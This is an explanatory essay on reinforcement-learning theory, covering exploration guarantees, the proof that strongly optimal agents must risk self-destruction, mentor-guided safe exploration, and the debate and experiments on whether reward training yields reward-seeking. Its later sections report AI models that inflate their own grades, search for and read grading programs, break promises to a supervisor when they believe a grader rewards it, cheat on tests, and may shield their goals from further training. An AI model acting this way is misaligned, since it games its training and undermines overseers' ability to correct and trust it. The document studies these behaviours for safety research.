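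Old beliefs were another obstacle. In 36% of the episodes that allowed the comparison, a model described the rule identically before and after the change. All the models were better at noticing that a new factor mattered than at noticing that a familiar factor now had the opposite effect.

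## Can any agent afford to keep trying everything?

The guarantees for changing environments discussed so far all assume a limit on the change, such as a variation budget. Another guarantee needs no such limit, but an agent that satisfies it has to keep trying everything, including actions that could destroy the agent.

### Environments that can change in any way

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) covers any deterministic environment that a computer program can generate. Later work added random ones. In each step, the agent acts and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, which can depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent doesn't know the rule behind the rewards. For example, two options might swap rewards after a million steps, or the agent might get a reward only if it correctly states whether the number of the current step is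 prime.

The value of a policy is its expected future reward, discounted and scaled so that a reward of 1 forever has a value of 1. In step t, let

gap(t) = best value achievable from here − value of the agent's policy from here

where "from here" means given everything that has happened. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap goes to zero with probability 1 in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over all steps so far goes to zero.

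*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates the difference with two options that give a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and 1/3. Strong optimality requires the probability of picking the better option to approach 1, while weak optimality only requires that option's share of all picks to approach 1. An agent that picks the worse option in steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the better one in all other steps, is weakly but not strongly optimal. An agent that picks the worse option with probability 1/t in step t is strongly optimal here, although it will also pick that option infinitely often.

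Strong optimality in all computable environments requires this kind of randomness. Suppose option A always gives 0.5, option B gives 0, and γ is 0.9. Each time an agent without randomness picks B, the gap is at least 0.05, so a strongly optimal one must eventually stop picking B. A second environment could give the same rewards up to the agent's last pick of B, but give a reward of 1 forever after one more pick. The agent has the same experience in both environments, so it never makes that pick.

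Lattimore and Hutter also proved that no deterministic program is even weakly optimal in every computable environment. For any such program, there is an environment that runs a copy of it and gives a reward of 1 only for actions the program doesn't choose. The agents described below are mathematical ideals, and experiments use versions that consider far fewer environments.

### Why rare random picks are not enough

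An ε-greedy agent with ε = 1/t explores forever, but it can still miss features that appear ever more rarely. Suppose one of two options leads through a door that is open only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on. If the agent would choose that option only by a random pick, its chance of going through when the door is open at step t is 1/(2t). From step 1,024 on, these chances add up to about 0.001, so an agent that hasn't gone through by then almost certainly never will. If ε falls more slowly, the agent can still miss a door that opens even more rarely.

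The agent can also miss a reward that is always available but takes several steps to reach. Suppose it has to pick the worse-looking option twice in a row to unlock a reward of 1 forever. From step 1,000 on, the chance that it ever does so at random is about 0.025%. Singh and colleagues' exploration schedule avoids this problem in a decision process because it counts the visits to each state. In a general environment, the agent may never be in the same situation twice, so there may be no repeat visits to count.

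### Agents that explore enough

The best-known agent for this setting is AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000. It starts with a prior probability for every computable environment, updates these probabilities with experience, and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. Like the optimal discounting learner described earlier, it may stop exploring too soon.

In an example from Cohen and colleagues, option A always gives 0.5. Option B either gives 0 forever or gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. A simplified version of AIXI initially considers these two possibilities equally likely. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, trying B in the first step raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But after a failed try in step 100, the probability that B will never improve is 102/103, and another try is worth at most about 0.455, less than the 0.5 from A. The agent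 then picks A forever, even if B improves later. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a bad prior can prevent AIXI from becoming optimal and that extra exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can help.

**Thompson sampling** draws one environment at random according to the agent's current probabilities. The agent follows the best policy for that environment long enough to cover most of its discounted future, then draws again. If the drawn environment predicts more reward than the true one can give, the agent finds this out by following the policy and receiving less. An environment that predicts too little reward loses probability when the agent follows a better policy and receives more than predicted.

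Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that Thompson sampling's expected gap goes to zero, but also that it isn't strongly optimal. In their example, a path to a higher reward may open at some unknown step, and the agent can check it only by giving up reward for two steps. Because the path might just have opened, the agent has to check it infinitely often. Halfway through each check it would do better to turn back, but it keeps acting as if the environment it has drawn were the true one. With γ = 0.9, the gap is at least 0.045 each time. Cohen and colleagues call Thompson sampling weakly optimal, but Leike and colleagues left open whether it is.

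**BayesExp** explores in bursts. Whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold that falls over time, it follows the policy from which it expects to learn the most. Because the prior has finite entropy, the agent has only a finite amount to learn, and the bursts become rarer. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists BayesExp as weakly optimal. According to Leike and colleagues, this requires the agent's planning horizon to grow more slowly than its age.

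Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, was the first agent proved to be strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) introduced it in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. Inq considers exploratory "expeditions" of every length. At each step, the more it expects to learn from an m-step expedition, the more likely it is to take that expedition's next step, up to a probability of 1/(m²(m + 1)). The chance that it chooses every step of a two-step expedition is therefore at most (1/12)², or 1 in 144, and for three steps it is at most 1 in 46,656. As Inq has less left to learn, these probabilities go to zero, and so does the gap between its performance and the optimum. The proof requires a bounded planning horizon, which ordinary discounting provides.

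AIQI, a newer agent that Kim and Lee (2026) describe in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, goes back to a constant ε. It predicts its future reward for each action without a model of the environment. Because its exploration rate never falls, it doesn't miss rare opportunities in the way the 1/t rule does, but its random picks always lose some reward. Kim and Lee proved that the right settings can make the long-run gap as small as desired if the agent's hypotheses include the true distribution of its own future rewards.

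### Curiosity killed the cat

Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020 that, with probability 1, every event within a strongly optimal agent's reach eventually either happens or stops being within reach. An event is within reach if some recognizable kind of situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan of k steps would cause the event with at least some minimum probability.

If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to cause its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in the second state "incapacitated". For a weakly optimal agent, the result covers only situations that recur in a lasting share of all steps.

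The theorem assumes "No Heaven", meaning that the agent can't reach a point from which its value approaches 1. Rewards of 1 can still occur infinitely often, for example by alternating with rewards of 0, which keeps the value near 0.5. Without this assumption, an agent that already receives nearly the maximum reward forever could safely stop exploring.

The proof uses the same idea as the example with options A and B:

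1. Suppose a strongly optimal agent tries some plan only finitely many times, say 50, although the situation for it keeps recurring.
2. Consider a second environment that is identical until the agent has completed the plan 51 times and then gives a reward of 1 forever. This environment is also computable.
3. The agent never completes the plan a 51st time, so it has the same experience in both environments and behaves in the same way.
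4. In the second environment, it could raise its value to nearly 1 by carrying out the plan once more. By the No Heaven assumption, its actual value stays below 1 by some margin. The gap therefore doesn't go to zero, which contradicts strong optimality.

The agent must therefore try every plan infinitely often. (For plans with several steps, the full proof counts each step individually.) If each try of a dangerous plan destroys the agent with probability p, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/1,000, that limit is about 50% after 693 tries and 0.005% after 10,000.

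The theorem doesn't limit how long this takes. Suppose an agent takes a dangerous action with probability 1/t at step t, starting after step 1,000. If the action is always fatal, the agent has an even chance of being destroyed by step 2,000. If it is fatal once in a thousand tries, the agent needs about 693 tries to reach an even chance, which would take around 10³⁰⁰ steps. So when the risk per try is small, an agent that is certain to be destroyed eventually may still face almost no danger in any realistic lifetime.

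The word "incapacitated" is also open to interpretation. Cohen and colleagues say it doesn't suit a chess program that has no way to destroy itself, but they argue that for a person or an autopilot, being unable to do so would mean a huge loss of ability. Under the theorem, though, an agent would also count as incapacitated if someone had merely fenced off the one dangerous cliff.

The agent has to take these risks because it must be optimal in every computable environment, however implausible. As a child, Cohen or a co-author wondered whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never find out. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. An agent could rule out such environments in advance, but then it would have no guarantee of optimality if one of them turned out to be real.

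### An agent in a trap counts as optimal

Asymptotic optimality is a weak standard because it compares the agent's value only with the best value still achievable from its current position. If the agent falls into a trap where every action gives a reward of 0, both values are 0, so an agent that destroys itself in the first step counts as strongly optimal by this standard.

Ordinary regret counts the reward lost by entering the trap, but no agent can keep regret low in every environment. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, where one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. If the rewards are 1 and 0 and each arrangement is equally likely, any agent loses about T/2 in reward on average over T steps.

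Most theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes, which is the last of the five assumptions behind the original guarantee. Papers on decision processes often call this ergodicity. Leike and colleagues proved that an agent whose expected gap goes to zero also has sublinear regret if it can always recover most of the lost value and its discounting meets some mild conditions. Without recoverability, even the optimal discounted policy can have regret proportional to T, because it may take a reward now that leads to a trap later.

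Researchers already knew that agents designed to achieve sublinear regret fall into traps. Cohen and colleagues' result is stronger because it shows that pursuing asymptotic optimality, which is much easier to achieve, is dangerous too.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Parents try to arrange a small child's surroundings so that exploring might break its arm but not its neck. Cohen and colleagues use this comparison to suggest that artificial agents may also need supervision while they explore. Their agent, Mentee, never explores by itself. It sometimes hands control to a mentor, who could be a person or another program, and learns from the results.

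Mentee assigns probabilities to the possible environments and to the mentor's possible policies. At each step, it estimates how much it would learn by letting the mentor act for one step, two steps and so on. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer to the mentor. When it doesn't defer, it takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward.

With a bounded planning horizon, Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero in every computable environment, and in the limit its value is at least as high as that of the mentor's policy from the same position. Mentee has only a finite amount to learn from the mentor, so it eventually predicts accurately what would happen if the mentor took over. If its own policy were worse than the mentor's, Mentee would detect this and change its policy.

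Cohen and colleagues tested a simplified Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid with reward dispensers and traps. Each cell was a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 in every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor. It deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The other three learners explored until they fell into traps, but they had no mentor to defer to.

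Mentee may outperform its mentor, as it did here, but it is not guaranteed to. If a new option becomes the best and the mentor never tries it, Mentee may never learn its value. Mentee's guarantee is relative to the mentor's performance. It holds even if the environment changes arbitrarily, but that performance may be a poor standard after a change the mentor misses.

Mentee is not completely safe either. A cautious mentor makes its exploration safe, but Mentee can still misjudge an unfamiliar situation and enter a trap while pursuing reward. The guarantee would still hold, because the mentor would do no better from inside the trap.

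### Comparing agent and mentor from the start

A later paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), addresses this weakness for agents that can ask a mentor for help. It calculates the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe by multiplying the chances for each round, so an agent that is 99.9% safe in every round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. The paper proves that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking the mentor or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the standard sense, the agent can become nearly as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often.

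The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to total reward in decision processes with irreversible mistakes. It compares the agent's total reward with the mentor's from the same starting state, so if the agent enters a trap the mentor would have avoided, all the reward it loses there counts against it. The agent assumes that what the mentor does in one state is nearly as good in similar states. It asks for help whenever it is considering an action that the mentor has not already shown it in a similar enough state.

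If states are points in a space with n dimensions, both the regret and the number of requests for help are of order

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

Both are sublinear, so the agent eventually performs almost as well as the mentor while rarely asking for help. Ignoring constants, the agent makes about 32,000 requests over a million steps for n = 1, but more than 530,000 for n = 10. It must also measure the distance between states perfectly. This guarantee requires a decision process with fixed probabilities for the next state, whereas Mentee's covers any computable environment.

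With stronger assumptions, an agent can be guaranteed to do better than its mentor. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy showing that, with a finite set of states, an agent can approach the optimum if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

### Caution without a mentor

An agent without a mentor may still be able to do nothing. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that in each round either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy. That policy's reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative in unfamiliar situations. They assume that similar situations give similar rewards and that the policy does well in at least one known situation.

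Liaw and Plaut proved that an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. An agent can achieve sublinear regret by acting only in situations similar to familiar ones and stopping where it has evidence of harm, provided that the situations it meets come from a fixed distribution. If all of them are far from anything familiar, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, because the agent can't safely find out where acting would be beneficial.

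Caution also loses reward where there is little danger. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests this in a bandit that may contain a trap. Ordinary Bayesian agents that started out wrongly believing the world was mostly safe repeatedly picked the trapped option because it usually gave a high reward. Thompson sampling reduced the loss only slightly. An agent that assigned no definite probability to the danger did better. But when the world was risky only 1% of the time, this cautious agent had substantially higher regret than the others.

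## Does training on reward lead an agent to pursue the most rewarding option?

The convergence theorems describe how a learner behaves in its training environment after enough exploration. Some people in debates about AI safety go further. They argue that because reinforcement learning converges to the policy that collects the most reward, an agent that trains for long enough will end up seeking reward. They conclude that the agent will take control of the reward signal if that gets it more reward than doing its task.

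Suppose a person trains a robot to tidy up by pressing a button whenever it puts a piece of trash in a can. Each press gives a reward of 1, and the robot throws away one piece a minute. If it could press the button itself once a second, it would get 60 times as much reward. A Q-learning robot with a lookup table would end up pressing the button if pressing it is one of the robot's available actions and the robot tries that action infinitely often in every state.

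Researchers call this wireheading, which means that the agent manipulates how its reward is measured instead of doing the task. It is an extreme form of reward-seeking, in which an agent chooses actions because it expects them to be rewarded, even when they depart from the intended task. A milder reward-seeker might leave the button alone but hide trash under the carpet when the person can't tell the difference.

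### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher with a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory, rejected the argument in 2022. He focused mainly on policy-gradient methods, which include the gradient bandit. In these methods, a reward is a number in the update rule. It makes the actions that led to it more likely in similar situations and strengthens whatever computations in the network produced them. When the person presses the button, the robot has just recognized trash and picked it up, so the update strengthens the computations that led it to do so. The robot may later learn that the button causes these updates, but its training has never strengthened a tendency to act in order to get the button pressed.

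Turner argues that this history matters because real agents don't meet the conditions of the convergence theorems, which guarantee the optimal policy from any starting point. An agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, which fits the 2020 proof by Cohen and colleagues that a strongly optimal agent must keep trying even dangerous plans. A language model can't try everything either, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token answers.

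A capable agent might also avoid some experiences on purpose. Many people never try an addictive drug because they foresee that it would change what they want, and an agent could avoid the reward button for the same reason. It might even set its own learning rate to zero, in which case the step sizes would no longer sum to infinity and the theorem for Q-learning would not apply.

The softmax equation supports Turner's point about exploration, since an option the agent never samples has no effect on training, however large its reward. Turner imagined a StarCraft glitch that gives a reward of a million after an exact sequence of 300 actions. Even an agent with a 90% chance of getting each action right would complete the sequence only about twice in 100 trillion attempts.

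Turner accepted that agents may care about reward. In the discussion that followed, he estimated a chance of about 60% that they come to value reward at least somewhat for its own sake, but only 2–5% that something very close to reward becomes their main aim.

### Does selecting for reward produce reward-seekers?

Some critics replied that, even without a theorem, we should expect agents to care about something like the measure they were selected on if the selection is strong enough. For example, an agent selected for human approval may keep pursuing approval even when people would object if they knew all the facts.

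Turner thought this argument would also support false conclusions. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet few people make that their goal. He also imagined a gunsmith who reasons that wolves with sniper rifles would have more offspring, so wolves will evolve sniper rifles. The rifles would be an advantage, but no series of mutations leads to them. Training that selects for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things.

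Reward rarely matches the intended task exactly. Suppose 20 of 1,000 coding problems have faulty tests that reject every correct solution. An agent that always solves the problem as intended earns a total reward of 980, while one that works out what each test will accept earns 1,000, so training slightly favors the second agent. Critics of Turner expect such differences in almost every task where people rate the answers, because an agent can usually earn slightly more reward by predicting the rating than by doing the task well. But the advantage in the coding example is only 0.02 per problem, which other features of training, such as regularization, could outweigh.

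Another reply is that the theorems are useful guides in practice. Developers who put a reward in one place usually get an agent that goes there, and nobody would use these methods if that didn't work. A method can indeed work when the conditions of its theorem aren't met. For example, a constant step size violates the conditions of Q-learning's convergence theorem but often helps when rewards change.

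Knowing that an agent was trained on reward helps predict what it does during training, but not why it does it. An agent that reliably goes to the left exit of a corridor may be seeking reward, seeking that exit or just turning left out of habit. If the reward moved to the right exit and the agent learned about it, only a reward-seeking agent would switch to the right exit.

### Keeping exploration incomplete on purpose

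Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, questioned the idea of convergence itself, because the real world is so complicated that an agent will never finish exploring it. A capable agent can also influence what it leaves unexplored. Byrnes says he has avoided cocaine all his life, for example, because he knows he would become addicted and doesn't want to be.

Byrnes described how an agent might come to care about its task instead of its reward. Early in training, doing the task and getting the reward nearly always go together, so the agent may come to value either or both, and Byrnes considers it hard to predict which. If it mostly values the task and understands its situation well, it may then avoid getting the reward without doing the task, because that would change what it values. Developers could help by preventing it from tampering with the reward signal until it can foresee this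 effect.

Byrnes concludes that agents won't necessarily try to maximize reward, which is a weaker claim than Turner's. He also didn't offer this as a safety plan. An agent that can protect a good goal from further training can also protect a bad one before its developers have corrected it.

An agent that wants to protect its goal may avoid reward or pursue it, depending on how it is trained. For example, an agent might want raspberries but find that blueberries bring more reward. If each reward immediately strengthens the desire that led to it, eating blueberries will make the agent want blueberries, so it has a reason to avoid them. If training instead compares whole policies after each episode and keeps those with the most reward, a policy of refusing blueberries will be discarded. The agent then has a reason to eat blueberries, because doing so preserves its desire for raspberries.

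Reinforcement learning for language models usually updates the weights after complete answers, which is closer to the case where the agent eats the blueberries. In October 2026, the safety lab Apollo Research reported that the language model GLM-5.3 sometimes considers how its actions in training will shape its later behavior.

### What a failed guarantee leaves open

If the convergence theorems don't apply, we have one fewer reason to expect a learner to seek reward, but that isn't evidence that it will do something else. It can still find the best option. For example, the theorems don't cover an explore-then-commit learner, because it stops exploring. But if it tries two options with success rates of 0.5 and 0.6 a thousand times each, it will commit to the better one in more than 99.99% of runs.

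Even when the theorems apply, they cover only options that the learner had in training. If a robot could never reach the button in training, pressing it is a new option, and the guarantee doesn't cover what the robot does once it can reach the button.

Turner's point about exploration is also much weaker for an agent that can learn about an option without trying it. One of his critics illustrated this with a two-option bandit in which a simple network receives no input and learns to pick the left option because only that one gives a reward. If the rewards are then swapped, the network keeps picking left until further training slowly changes its weights.

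Suppose a different network receives a record of its recent choices and rewards, and trains on many bandits in which the options sometimes swap reward probabilities. It can learn to treat a run of failures as evidence of a swap. Say the good option succeeds 75% of the time, the bad one 25%, and there is a 1% chance that they have just swapped. Each failure of the chosen option triples the odds of a swap. The probability is 45% after four failures in a row and 71% after five, so the best policy is to switch after the fifth. The trained network can follow this policy without changing its weights. If its input also indicates which option is currently better, it can learn to switch before it fails.

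This network was produced by policy-gradient training, which uses reward only as a number in the update rule. But the trained network tracks where the reward is and goes after it. So even if Turner is right about how the training works, that training may still produce a network that pursues reward.

Language models also begin reinforcement learning already knowing a lot about rewards, tests and graders from their training on text. Turner acknowledged in a note added in 2025 that he hadn't understood this in 2022. Pretraining lets a model reason about reward early in reinforcement learning, and training on human feedback may well strengthen that reasoning. Turner still considers the question empirical.

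How quickly this reasoning spreads depends on how common it is at the start. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the spread of a trait to its correlation with reproductive success. In reinforcement learning, a trait can be any feature of an answer, such as whether the model mentions a grader. For a simple update that changes each answer's probability in proportion to its advantage, the share p of answers with the trait changes by

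η · p · (1 − p) · (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

where η is the learning rate. Suppose η is 0.1 and answers with the trait earn 0.1 more. If 30% of answers have the trait, one update adds about 0.2 percentage points. If 1% have it, the update adds about 0.01 points, and if none do, it adds nothing.

In experiments with a small set of possible answers, *Trait Hitchhiking* kept the rewards the same and varied only a trait's starting frequency and its correlation with reward. Traits that correlated positively with reward became more common, even though the reward didn't depend on them directly, and traits that correlated negatively became less common. The equation predicted these changes very closely. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a similar "rich-get-richer" pattern, in which training amplifies what a model already tends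 to do. Turner was therefore right that a tendency must be present before reward can strengthen it, but pretraining can supply the first examples of that tendency.

### Letting models grade themselves

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) studies models that control their own reward, and first works out when manipulating that reward is optimal. Suppose an action that manipulates the measurement always gives the maximum reward of 1, while honest work gives at most r on average, with r below 1. With discount factor γ, manipulating forever is worth 1/(1 − γ). Doing honest work once and then manipulating forever is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is less by at least 1 − r. An optimal agent therefore manipulates at every step, as long as it always can.

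This describes the optimal policy, and training may not find it. Africa and Ting therefore trained two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence summaries of news articles. Each run had 500 rounds. The researchers compared three ways of setting the reward:

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward | How far its grade exceeds its true score on summaries |
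| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | No | An external score | – |
| Honest | Yes | An external score | about 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | about 0.92 |

When Llama's own grade set its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its true score stayed near 0.05. When an external score set the reward, its true score reached about 0.20. The models already overrated their summaries when their grades had no effect on the reward. Since the prompts were the same in both self-grading conditions, the remaining gap of about 0.37 comes from letting the grade set the reward.

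Models inflated their own grades less where answers were clearly right or wrong. In the Selfgrade condition, grades on film reviews exceeded the true score by about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 75% of the problems right.

The experiment shows that reinforcement learning readily finds a way to manipulate the reward when the model can easily try it. It is less informative about Turner's argument, because exploration was no obstacle. The model had to write a grade in every round and would sometimes write a high one by chance. The results also don't show whether the model sought reward or learned a habit of writing high grades, since both would look the same in this experiment.

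### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can separate reward-seeking from habit by changing what a model believes about rewards and checking whether its behavior changes accordingly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies saved at different stages of training. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement-learning run that aimed to improve o3's capabilities and included no safety training.

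The researchers changed beliefs by training models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that presented some claim as fact. They didn't simply put the claim in the prompt, because a capable model might not believe it or might recognize the test. In one case, the claims concerned two equivalent ways to build a list in Python, a "comprehension" and a "for-loop":

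1. One copy of the model reads that the grader prefers comprehensions and that users prefer loops.
2. Another copy reads the reverse.
3. Both copies solve the same coding problems. The measure of reward-seeking is how much more often the first copy writes comprehensions.

For example, if the copies write comprehensions 80% and 30% of the time, the gap in favor of the grader is 50 percentage points. The documents might also make comprehensions more familiar in general, but that would affect both copies and cancel out.

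The documents had to describe both parties' preferences. In preliminary tests, they described only one party's, and models inferred that the other party wanted the same thing. A model could then follow the grader to please the user.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favored the party it was trained to please. They also tested a version that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. Its average gap in favor of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

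Across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 sided more with the grader at later stages of training. Its choices between parties other than the grader changed much less, so it hadn't simply become more responsive to whatever the documents described. The trend was stronger in some sets of tasks than in others.

Another test made the model choose between honesty and finishing a task. The model promised a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for the task. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other version swapped these preferences. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

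| o3 checkpoint | Believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 for the late one.

The models in this experiment learned about the new preferences from text and changed their behavior without receiving any reward for following them. Neither an agent with only fixed habits nor one that had to try an option before learning its reward would have done this. The result is direct evidence against the idea that incomplete exploration will keep trained agents from pursuing reward, at least for models that have learned from large amounts of text.

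This evidence is limited because it comes mainly from coding tasks and one training run, and the released version of o3 also had safety training. The documents may also have influenced behavior in other ways. Both sets made the early checkpoint break far fewer promises, probably because they discussed honesty so much. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect another goal, so the results don't show what o3 ultimately aimed for.

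Doing what a grader rewards is also different from taking control of the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, describes a late checkpoint that was asked by a user for a random odd number. A stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4. It didn't give the user an odd number, but it didn't tamper with the grader either. Some checkpoints came closer to tampering. In up to a third of the runs on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, they searched for the grading program and read it.

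Training would not reinforce some forms of reward tampering even if a model tried them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, gives the example of an agent that raises the reward recorded in a log file but not the reward used in training. The training update uses the unchanged reward, so it does not make the tampering more likely.

### Does varied training favor reward-seeking?

Modern language models train on many kinds of tasks. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) develops a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning, and verifies it on several training setups. The framework predicts that, with the same total computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

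The softmax equation helps explain why. Suppose a network trains in M environments. Each environment has a trick that works only there, and the network initially uses it with probability p. Reasoning about what the grader wants works in every environment, and the network initially does this with probability q. Assume that both approaches always earn the full reward where they work and that everything else earns almost nothing.

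While both strategies are rare, each successful strategy gains in proportion to how often the network uses it. If p is larger than q, the trick grows faster when there is only one environment. With M environments, each trick gets only 1/M of the training, while reasoning about the grader benefits from all of it. This general strategy therefore takes over first if

M · q > p

If the network uses each trick 1% of the time and reasons about the grader 0.01% of the time, more than 100 environments are enough for reward-seeking to dominate. If it reasons about the grader a tenth as often, more than 1,000 are needed. *Physics of RL* finds a similar trade-off in a toy model, where greater variety can make reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out less likely. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is nearly a straight line on a logarithmic plot. But variety can't help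 if the network practically never reasons about the grader during the run, because there is then no such reasoning to strengthen.

Variety in training tasks therefore counts against Turner's claim that training mainly strengthens task-specific behavior. He anticipated this in 2022, noting that many different tasks might all reinforce reasoning about reward, while only its own task would reinforce each narrow skill. He added that such training selects just as strongly for agents that do what the tasks reward.

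Doing what the user wants also works across environments. In the calculation above, all the training would reinforce it too, so varied environments alone give reward-seeking no advantage over it. Which strategy wins depends on how common each is at the start and how often the grader rewards something the user doesn't want.

In the example with 20 faulty tests in 1,000, reasoning about the grader earns 0.02 more per problem. In the earlier softmax example, the probability of choosing an option that earned 1 more took about 540 steps to rise from 1% to 50%. With an advantage of 0.02, the same rise would take 50 times as long, or about 27,000 steps. Reward-seeking would eventually become dominant in this simple model, but training may end first, and fixing the faulty tests would remove its advantage.

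Fixing flaws in the grader would not make training select against an existing reward-seeker. If the grader always rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker and an agent that follows the developers' wishes earn the same reward, so training favors neither. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that a wider range of training tasks would be enough to remove reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that related motivations also make an AI likely to do well in training but carry different risks. For example, an agent might care about surviving the selection process instead of its reward in the current episode.

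OpenAI found that using reinforcement learning to reward beneficial traits in varied, realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of benchmarks of good behavior, including in areas the training didn't cover. The improvements persisted when testers tried to provoke bad behavior. Such tests can't easily show what the model learned to pursue, because a reward-seeking model that recognized it was being evaluated would also do well.

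Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, is more pessimistic about the evidence so far. According to the introduction to his lectures in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he thinks current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalize cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

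An experiment at Anthropic suggests that an agent trained on reward may pursue high scores only in situations that resemble its training. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Richard Qi and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a version of Claude on the most flawed training environments they could find. The model, "Hacker Opus", cheated readily on tests and benchmarks, but in situations without hacking or grading it behaved no worse than the regular model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet when someone urged it to. The researchers could get it to do such things, though, by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.
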